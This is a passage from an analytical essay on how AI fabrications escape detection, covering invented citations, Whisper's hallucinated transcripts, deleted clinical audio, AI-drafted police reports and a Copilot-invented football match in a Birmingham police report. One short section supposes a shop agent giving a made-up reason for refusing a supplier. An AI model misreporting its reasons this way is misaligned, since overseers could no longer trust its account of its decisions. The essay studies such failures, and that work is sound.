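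The researchers also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that contained unmatched references and later appeared in journals. An estimated 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. The sample excludes preprints that journals rejected, so it may understate how many invented references journals kept out.

Invented references are hard to notice partly because they are spread thinly across many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. A reviewer who looks up a few references in a typical affected paper will probably find that they all exist.

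### Invented titles that count as real

In Zhao and colleagues' *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, a title missing from the main databases still counts as valid if Google Scholar lists it with at least three citations, or if the exact title appears in at least three records there. This keeps real works from being marked invalid just because the databases lack them. Requiring three records also keeps an invented title from being validated by the one paper in which it first appeared.

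But the rule also accepts any invented title that appears in enough papers. Suppose 100 invented titles each appear in one paper, and another appears in 50 papers. That makes 150 invented references, but the rule accepts the 50 that share a title, so the count is only 100.

The same invented reference can appear in several papers without anyone copying it from another paper. If a model strongly favors one invented title for a topic, several researchers may each get it from the model and cite it. Models often repeat invented package names in this way, and an invented title cited by three papers would count as valid.

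Zhao and colleagues found that the upward trend remained whether the threshold was two citations or three. A widely cited invented reference passes as real at either threshold, so the test does not address this problem. Removing the rule might help. Real but poorly indexed works would then go unmatched, but they would also have been unmatched before 2022, and the method subtracts that earlier rate.

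### Papers that exist only as citations

A citation index collects papers, extracts their reference lists, matches each reference to a paper it already holds and counts the matches. The librarian Aaron Tay explains in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that when Google Scholar finds no match, it can create an entry from the reference alone, labelled as a citation. This is useful for a book that exists only in print, but an invented paper can also get an entry and then accumulate citations. According to Tay, the indexes OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar appear not to create such entries, though loose matching may credit an invented reference to a real paper with a similar title.

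Zhao and colleagues measured the share of references that matched no publication but already appeared in Google Scholar as citations. That share has risen steeply since 2024 in all four collections. Anyone who searches Google Scholar for one of these titles will find it, but the entry is not an independent record, because the invented reference produced it.

Researchers credited with an invented paper can sometimes expose it. Naddaf and Quill describe one such case in *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*. Google Scholar notified the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac that a dental journal had cited him, but he did not recognize the cited work. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021.

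A better-known invented reference is "Education Governance and Datafication", which many reference lists attribute to the education researchers Ben Williamson and Nelli Piattoeva. They have published together on related subjects but never wrote this paper. In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, Williamson (2026) followed it through Google Scholar, where Tay found 43 citations to it.

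Nobody has established where the reference came from. Some of the papers citing it are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so a person may have merged two real works by mistake. Tay suspects those dates could be wrong, because the papers come from very poor sources. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarizes an analysis which found that such references combine real authors, journals, dates and keywords in predictable ways. If so, models could have produced this one more than once.

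Tay suggests several ways the reference could have spread. Authors may have found the Google Scholar entry and cited it, or copied it from another paper's reference list. Language models may have found it on web pages, or invented slightly different versions that Google Scholar then merged with it. It is unclear from the 43 citations how much each route contributed. The citations are also poor evidence that the paper exists, since most may be copies of one another.

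When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the paper, it answered that the paper existed and cited a page from another journal, but that page only cited the nonexistent paper. The paid version sometimes found a social media post by the supposed authors and identified the reference as fake, but its answer varied with the wording of the question. The title has 43 citations, so it would also pass Zhao and colleagues' test for a valid reference.

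### References with several wrong fields

GPTZero, a company that detects AI writing, scanned 4,841 papers that the AI conference NeurIPS accepted in 2025 and reported 100 invented references in 53 of them. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted the references by their most obvious fault:

| Most obvious fault | References |
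|---|---|
| Everything invented | 66 |
| Real and invented details mixed | 27 |
| Identifier belongs to a different paper | 4 |
| Unfilled placeholder | 2 |
| Plausible title that does not exist | 1 |

One mixed reference correctly named nine authors who had published together in 2020, but gave the wrong title, volume, issue and pages. Another reference, on "few-shot learning", had an arXiv number that led to a real paper with a different title and authors. Ansari recorded a mismatched identifier as a secondary fault in 29 more references, so about a third of the 100 references had one. A reviewer who clicked on those links might have seen a real paper and stopped checking.

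Ansari's main finding is that all 100 references had more than one kind of fault, which Ansari presents as the reason reviewers missed them. But Ansari, the only coder, assigned every reference both a main and a secondary category, so the 100% figure partly follows from the method. An invented reference with a plausible title automatically fits two categories. Extra errors also make a reference easier to expose by comparing all its fields with one record. Two references passed review with text such as "Firstname Lastname" in place of authors' names, which suggests that the reviewers were not checking references at all.

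One of the invented references also appeared, word for word, in the first version of another group's preprint from December 2024. Ansari concludes that a language model probably learned it from that preprint during training. The timing makes this doubtful. The conference took place in December 2025, and GPT-5, for example, which came out that August, has a reported knowledge cutoff of October 2024, two months before the preprint. A person or a search tool could have copied the reference, or a model could have invented it twice.

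### Dead links and web archives

Web pages disappear, so a link that was real when an author cited it can fail a year later, just as an invented one does. Web archives such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine can help tell the two apart because they keep dated copies. A copy from before the citing paper appeared, with a matching title and text, shows that the page existed.

If a web archive has no copy of a cited page, that is weak evidence that the reference was invented, unless the archive holds nearly every other page from the same site and period. An archived copy is evidence that the reference is real only if it matches what the author attributed to the page, because an invented reference can include a real address or DOI.

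Zhao and colleagues removed news articles, reports and other non-academic sources before counting, so their total does not include invented references to such pages.

### Whether automated checking can contain the problem

Most of the failures so far occurred where nobody checked references systematically, which is a reason for optimism. The tools exist, and looking up a title or DOI takes moments. Ansari proposes that conferences check every submission automatically, as many already do for plagiarism. Penalties may also make authors more careful. Denny and colleagues report that arXiv has proposed long bans for authors who submit invented references, and that some computing education venues reject such papers without review.

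Software can also prevent models from inventing some references. Tay describes research tools that search a fixed collection of papers and give each passage an identifier. The model writes only the identifier, so it cannot make up an author or a title. Ordinary software then confirms that the identifier belongs to a retrieved passage and inserts the full reference from the database. A chatbot that searches the open web cannot easily work this way because it has no fixed collection to check against.

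Models with web search still make many errors in references. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave three such models the titles and authors of 931 real papers and asked for full references. Only 50.9% of the references were correct in every field, and accuracy was much lower for recent papers than for famous ones. When the models revised their references using records from a lookup tool, the share rose to 78.3%. However, the researchers had used the same tool to build much of their answer key, so some of the improvement may reflect the shared source.

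False alarms are a practical obstacle. Suppose a checker flags 95% of invented references and 1% of real ones, and 0.39% of all references are invented, as Zhao and colleagues estimate for arXiv. Among 100,000 references, it would flag about 370 invented ones and 1,000 real ones, so nearly three in four flags would be wrong. A person would have to examine each flagged reference. The citing author is the best person to do this, since someone who has read a paper can usually produce a copy. Denny and colleagues recommend sending the flags to authors before review begins.

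Scholarly databases are also filling with invented material. 404 Media's *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* reports on a preprint about Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, two people who do not exist. Language models repeatedly produce their names when asked to make up experts, and the pair appear in hundreds of AI-generated documents, including academic papers. 404 Media notes that some AI-generated papers of this kind have real DOIs, because anyone with a free account can create one on the repository Zenodo. Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar then index these papers without verification, according to the article. A reference to such a paper would pass a check of its title, authors and DOI, because all three match an existing document.

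Checking has not contained the problem so far. Denny and colleagues confirmed three invented references in the 2025 proceedings of the main computing education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings, where 2.3% of papers contained at least one. Checks at submission could probably stop most wholly invented references if they compared every field of a reference with a single record and ignored entries that exist only as citations. They would not remove invented references that earlier papers have already spread.

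They would also miss real papers cited for claims those papers do not make. Zhao and colleagues consider this error more common than invented titles and harder to detect. Every field of such a reference is correct, so a checker has to compare the claim with the text of the cited paper.

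## Fabrications that no independent record can contradict

Anyone who doubts a reference can search for the paper. A patient who doubts a sentence in a medical note may have nothing to search, because the note is often the only record of what was said. Four conditions can leave a fabrication uncontradicted, and the invented parcel delivery could meet any of them:

- Someone destroyed the record. The driver scanned the parcel, but the carrier deleted its scans before the customer complained.
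- Nobody ever made a record. The driver left the parcel at a door without scanning it, and no camera covered the door.
- Nobody consults the record. The carrier's database places the parcel at the depot, but the shop closes the complaint without looking.
- Every available record derives from the fabrication. The shop copied the agent's reply into its order history and then into a weekly report, and both now show a delivery.

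As long as the carrier's database survives, a lookup can expose the fabrication. If the scan is gone or never existed, the customer has only indirect evidence, such as a neighbor who saw the van. Derived records are the most misleading, because the customer finds several matching entries and has no reason to think anything is missing.

### Whisper's invented sentences

OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-to-text model, in September 2022. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues tested it in April and May 2023 on 13,140 recordings averaging about ten seconds. The recordings came from a research archive of interviews, some with people who have aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain injury. The archive also held human transcripts, which served as ground truth.

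The researchers ran every recording through Whisper twice. They then reviewed by hand the recordings whose two transcripts differed by several words and contained more words than the speaker had used. For 187 recordings (1.4%), at least one transcript contained phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. Invented text appeared in 312 of the 26,280 transcripts (1.2%).

One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter." In April, Whisper added a sentence about combining softened butter in a large mixing bowl, and in May it added one about dipping two or three sticks in egg wash. The researchers classed 38% of the 312 transcripts as potentially harmful because the added text, for example, described violence or gave someone a false name, relative or illness. After one speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, Whisper added a passage about killing people.

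Whisper transcribed each of 187 recordings twice, and 312 of the 374 transcripts contained invented text. It must therefore have invented something both times for 125 recordings and only once for the other 62. A clinic that makes and saves only one transcript would not see this variation, and the invented sentence about softened butter would look as reliable as the words the speaker really said.

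The variation is surprising because Koenecke and colleagues left the temperature at its default of 0 and used the same audio in both runs. OpenAI may have changed the model between April and May. Its Whisper software can also raise the temperature automatically when a first attempt looks unreliable.

Koenecke and colleagues acknowledge that they probably undercounted fabrications. Their search relied on differences between the two runs, so it missed any that Whisper repeated word for word.

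The rates from spring 2023 are out of date. When the researchers ran the 187 recordings again in December 2023, only 12 (6%) still produced invented text. Chance cannot explain the drop, because in the spring, when one transcript of a recording contained invented text, another transcript of the same recording also did about 80% of the time. The researchers attribute the drop to updates that OpenAI made in late November.

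Invented text was more common for speakers with aphasia (1.7% of recordings) than for other speakers (1.2%). It was more likely in transcripts of recordings with longer stretches of silence or background noise, and people with aphasia pause more. They may also find it harder to dispute a transcript.

### Nabla's deleted recordings

In October 2024, the Associated Press published an investigation of Whisper's use in hospitals, *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024). It reported that more than 30,000 clinicians had started using a Whisper-based tool from the company Nabla to transcribe and summarize visits. Nabla estimated that the tool had transcribed 7 million visits. Nabla's chief technology officer, Martin Raison, told the reporters that the tool erased the original audio for "data safety reasons."

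William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, objected to deleting the audio: "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth." Deletion also prevents the weaker check of having the model transcribe the recording again. Someone could still generate a new summary from the saved transcript, but if the transcript contains an invented symptom, every new summary may repeat it.

Nabla (2024) replied four days after the story, in *Assessing the reliability of Nabla's speech-to-text engine*. It had trained its own model, starting from Whisper, on 7,000 hours of medical audio. It ran this model on the 187 recordings from the Whisper study, and reviewers who compared the output with the human transcripts in three passes found no invented text. Nabla added that the raw transcript never enters a patient's record, and it had told the Associated Press that clinicians must edit and approve the notes.

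The test is good evidence that Nabla's model had lost Whisper's faults. It is weaker evidence that the model had no faults of its own, because the researchers had picked those 187 recordings because Whisper failed on them. Speech-to-text services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two other companies also produced no comparable inventions on these recordings. A model that invented text in 1% of all recordings, and was no more likely to fail where Whisper does, would pass all 187 about 15% of the time. The recordings were also short interview clips rather than medical consultations, and Nabla graded its own model.

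Nabla could run this test only because someone had kept the audio and transcribed it by hand. A clinic could not have repeated the test on its own patients if Nabla had erased their recordings.

Some evidence survives the deletion. The doctor still remembers the visit when approving the note, so approval is the last point at which the note can be checked against a source the model did not produce. Patients can object if they read the note. Prescriptions and test orders come from other steps of the visit and may conflict with it. This evidence exposes odd inventions better than ordinary ones. Burke and Schellmann report that Whisper once invented a medication called "hyperactivated antibiotics," which a pharmacist would notice at once, whereas an invented week of headaches would not conflict with any other record.

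### Errors in model-written medical notes

Summarizing can introduce fabrications even if the transcript is perfect. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari et al., 2025), clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from model-written notes and judged that 1.47% contained hallucinations. They also found that the notes left out 3.45% of what they should have included.

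Even a low rate of invention per sentence can affect many notes. If each sentence in a 30-sentence note had a 1.47% chance of being invented, independently of the rest, 36% of notes would contain at least one invention. The real share is probably lower, since errors tend to cluster in difficult notes. But a test that compares notes with transcripts cannot find anything the speech-to-text step invented earlier, because that requires checking the transcripts against the audio.

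### First drafts of police reports

Axon, a maker of police body cameras, sells Draft One, which uses a language model to draft an officer's report from the camera's audio. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in *Axon's Draft One is Designed to Defy Transparency* (2025) that the product did not save the first draft. The officer edits the draft and files the result, so a later reader cannot tell which sentences the model wrote.

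If the camera's recording survives, a defense lawyer can still check whether a suspect made the statement that the report attributes to them. But without the software's draft, the lawyer can't establish who put a false statement there. The officer could blame the software, and nobody could prove otherwise. The officer's memory may not settle the matter either, because someone who reads a plausible draft soon after an incident could come to remember an invented detail as real. The memory would then no longer be an independent record.

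California's Senate Bill 524, in force since January 2026, requires police agencies that use AI to write the first draft of a report to keep that draft for as long as they keep the official report. They must also record who used the software and which footage it worked from. The draft shows where a sentence came from, but checking whether the sentence is true requires the footage. If the camera did not capture something, such as a smell or a movement out of frame, the officer's account may be the only record of it.

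### A model's account of its own reasons

Suppose the shop's agent turns down a supplier and explains that the price was too high. The execution log shows the supplier's offer and the agent's refusal, but no reason, because the tools didn't require one. The agent may have made up the reason afterward, just as a chatbot playing twenty questions names an object at the end that it never chose at the start.

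If the platform saved the hidden reasoning that the model wrote before the refusal, that reasoning is better evidence than an explanation requested a week later, because it could have influenced the decision. But it is also model output and can leave out something that mattered.

An operator that has kept the full text the agent worked from can get firmer evidence by lowering the price in that text and rerunning the decision several times. If the agent still refuses every time, the price did not decide the matter. If the agent now accepts, its explanation gains support, though this shows only that price can change the decision, not that the agent reasoned as it described.

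### A video call that nobody recorded

Human conversations often leave no record either, and a case in Birmingham, England, shows how much an investigator can recover afterwards. In October 2025, the city council's Safety Advisory Group, which advises on the safety of public events, decided that fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend a match against Aston Villa. The group relied mainly on West Midlands Police, which had changed its view of the fans partly because of a video call with Dutch police. The Dutch police had dealt with disorder around a Maccabi match in Amsterdam in November 2024.

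Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, examined the decision at the government's request. In *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), he reports that he could not establish exactly what the Dutch police had said. Nobody recorded the call, the participants' accounts differ, and the British officer who attended threw away his handwritten notes after turning them into an email.

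The events in Amsterdam left much better evidence than the call did. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a UK parliamentary report, compares the Dutch police's later account with reports by the mayor of Amsterdam and the Dutch justice inspectorate. All three describe some initial disorder by Maccabi fans, followed by a violent and antisemitic response from some local people, and they contradict several of the force's claims. For example, the force wrote that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into the river, but the Dutch police and official reports describe one Maccabi fan being thrown into a canal.

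The number of officers deployed shows the limits of such evidence. The British force wrote that the Dutch had used 5,000. Its own records of the call gave about 2,000, and Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors that the figure was 1,200. The commanders also said they had mentioned 5,000 officers during the call, but in connection with a match in Paris. Investigators can therefore reject 5,000 as the figure for Amsterdam without knowing whether someone misheard it. The force's former chief constable, Craig Guildford, later called it a "professional assumption," so a person may have produced it without using a model.

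### The football match that nobody looked up

After public criticism of the ban, the Safety Advisory Group asked the force to set out its evidence in writing for a meeting on 24 October. The force's report said that Maccabi Tel Aviv had last played in the UK against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. There was no such match. According to Gizmodo, the two clubs have never met, and West Ham played the Greek club Olympiacos that day.

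The claim was very easy to check, because football competitions publish all their results, making the list effectively complete, and a club's first team cannot play two opponents at once. Yet the claim passed through the force and reached the advisory group. Cooke found that some of the report's material had bypassed the force's intelligence unit, and that the officer in charge of intelligence had no part in preparing it. The Home Affairs Committee also criticized the advisory group for challenging the police too little, while accepting that the group would not have wanted to second-guess a partner organization.

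Finding the source of the claim took longer than disproving it. On 1 December, Guildford attributed the match to "social media scraping." On 6 January 2026 he told the committee that it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. Another person at the force told inspectors that it came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and Guildford confirmed this in a letter dated 12 January. The committee concluded that he had not known this earlier and had not deliberately misled it, but should have found out.

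Gizmodo reports that Microsoft could not reproduce the error. That failure is weak evidence about what Copilot returned in October, and it is no evidence about whether the match took place, which the published results had already settled. A saved copy of the original search would have shown what Copilot produced.

The invented match cannot have caused the original ban, because the group imposed it on 16 October, eight days before considering the written report. The match still mattered, since the group's chair described the later meeting as "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue." Other AI output may have influenced the original decision. The committee saw confidential evidence that some of the force's main claims about Amsterdam also came from Copilot, including some in a letter the force sent to the chair on 10 October. Cooke found that the briefing on 16 October did not repeat the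 letter's errors, but he thought the commanders would have had them in mind when they recommended the ban.

In August 2026 the Independent Office for Police Conduct announced that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The investigation is still open and does not mean that any of the five will face disciplinary proceedings.

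Whisper also produces captions for deaf people, who cannot check them against the sound without relying on someone who can hear it. Christian Vogler, a deaf researcher at Gallaudet University, told Burke and Schellmann that deaf people have no way of identifying invented text among the rest.

### Bixonimania

In spring 2024, two papers about an eye condition called bixonimania appeared on a preprint site. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, had made up the disease to see whether AI systems would absorb it. *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed*, from Straight Arrow News, recounts that the papers' author, his university and its city were also fictitious. Chatbots soon began to describe the disease as real. One said it affected one person in 90,000, and another advised people with the condition to see a doctor.

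Humans invented bixonimania, so a chatbot that repeated the name was copying a false source rather than fabricating. The case still shows how records with the same origin can seem to confirm one another. Someone who looked up the name in mid-2024 could have found two papers and several chatbots that agreed with them. According to Qazinform's *Scientists invent fake illness and AI spreads it as real*, a genuine study in the medical journal *Cureus* later cited the disease as if it were established, and the journal eventually retracted the study. None of these sources added evidence to the first paper, just as the 43 citations of a nonexistent education paper do not make it real.

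A careful reader could have recognized, without checking any outside record, that the disease was invented. The papers referred to Starfleet Academy, from *Star Trek*, and Futurism notes further references to *The Simpsons* and *The Lord of the Rings*. Ordinary fabrications contain no such deliberate clues. The disease's absence from medical reference works would have been only a weak warning, since a real but newly described disease would be absent too.

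Independent records now exist because Osmanovic Thunström revealed the experiment and the papers have been retracted, but these records have not fully corrected chatbots' answers. About two years after the papers appeared, ChatGPT told the journal *Nature* that bixonimania was probably made up, then described it as real when asked again a few days later.

The experiment also had an author who knew the truth and intended to tell it. If a model had invented the disease, nobody could have come forward to say it was made up. Doctors might eventually have noticed that the condition never turned up in patients, but irritated eyes and dark eyelids are common, so some patients would have seemed to fit the description.

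### Keeping recordings and protecting privacy

Deleting a medical recording protects the patient from leaks, unwanted commercial use and disclosure in later disputes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Burke and Schellmann that she had refused to sign a form allowing a health network to share the audio of her child's visit with outside vendors, including Microsoft's cloud service. She objected to for-profit companies having the conversation. Keeping the recording at the clinic would meet that objection, though the clinic could still suffer a breach.

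Storage is the smallest cost of keeping the recordings. A 15-minute conversation takes up about 3.6 megabytes at a quality adequate for speech, so 7 million of them would need about 25 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard drives. Securing the recordings and handling requests for them both cost more. Listening to them all would take 1.75 million hours.

Clinics could measure how often notes contain fabrications by checking a sample of recordings. Suppose a company keeps 300 randomly chosen recordings, with the patients' consent, and compares each with its note. If 1% of notes contained a fabrication, the chance of finding none in the sample would be about 5%. Listening to all 300 recordings would take 75 hours. An audit of this size could have tested Nabla's tool on real visits and still let the company delete nearly all the audio. But patients who consent may differ from those who refuse,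 and the audit would not catch errors in notes outside the sample.

Keeping every recording for a limited time would help individual patients. A clinic could, for instance, delete the audio a month after the patient gets access to the note. This works only for errors that someone notices within the month, and an invented allergy may go unnoticed until another doctor reads the note years later. A patient's own copy would last longer without adding to the clinic's archive. Keeping only a hash of the audio would protect privacy but could not expose an invention, because nobody can reconstruct speech from a hash.

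For police reports, however, the privacy argument for deleting the first draft is weak, because the draft is short, it reveals little that the final report does not, and a person's liberty may depend on it. How long to keep body-camera footage is a harder question, because the footage can show bystanders, victims and the inside of homes.

### Why surviving without contradiction is not confirmation

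A record gains credibility from a check only to the extent that the check could have exposed it as false. Suppose a check contradicts an invented record with probability d and never contradicts a true one. If a proportion f of the records are invented, the share of inventions among those that survive the check is:

f(1 − d) / (f(1 − d) + 1 − f)

With f at 10%, the results are:

| Chance that the check exposes an invention | Share of inventions among surviving records |
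|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 20% | 8.2% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

If no independent record exists, d is zero, and surviving later checks is no evidence that an output is true. Ten doctors may read a note over ten years without objecting to it, but if none of them was at the visit, their silence is no stronger evidence than one reader's. Approval by the clinician who was at the visit is some evidence, but its strength depends on how carefully clinicians read, which is unknown unless someone tests them with notes that contain planted errors.

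How long a claim has survived can also be misleading. Each failed installation makes an invented software package less plausible, but an invented symptom in an old note becomes harder to dispute each year as the patient's and doctor's memories fade. The note may seem more credible if later notes copy it, as happens when an agent's saved notes repeat a false report.

### Why known rates come from checkable domains

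Researchers can count fabrications only where they can recognize them. Most of the available rates therefore concern software packages, references and tool calls, which can be checked against registries, databases and logs. Suppose models invent 2% of package names and 2% of statements in medical notes. If a registry exposes every invented name, but doctors and patients catch only 5% of the invented statements, then checks on 100,000 items of each kind would find 2,000 invented names and 100 invented statements. The fabrication rate would appear 20 times higher for package names, although the true rates are equal.

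The errors discovered in Birmingham show the same bias. The invented match became the best-known error in the police report, and anyone could disprove it by checking published results. No comparable source can show which of the force's statements about the video call were accurate.

The bias affects which fabrications people know about, but it doesn't show whether the true rate is higher or lower where checks are impossible. It could be higher, because developers can use a registry or an execution log to train models not to invent package names and tool calls. They can't do this for events that left no record, so fabrications may persist longer there. The rate could also be lower, because researchers often choose tasks that models were already known to fail at, and some tests are built to provoke failure. Whisper's rate was about 1%, while some models invented most of their references, probably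 in part because a model transcribing speech has the answer in its input and a model asked for an obscure reference does not.

Researchers can partly make up for the missing records by creating them for a sample of conversations. Actors can hold mock consultations from a script, or volunteers can agree to let researchers keep their audio. Either method yields a fabrication rate for conversations that resemble real ones, although people may speak more clearly and pause less when they know the recording will be studied. In the Whisper study, much of the invented text appeared during pauses, so a test with fluent actors could make a transcription tool look safer than it is.
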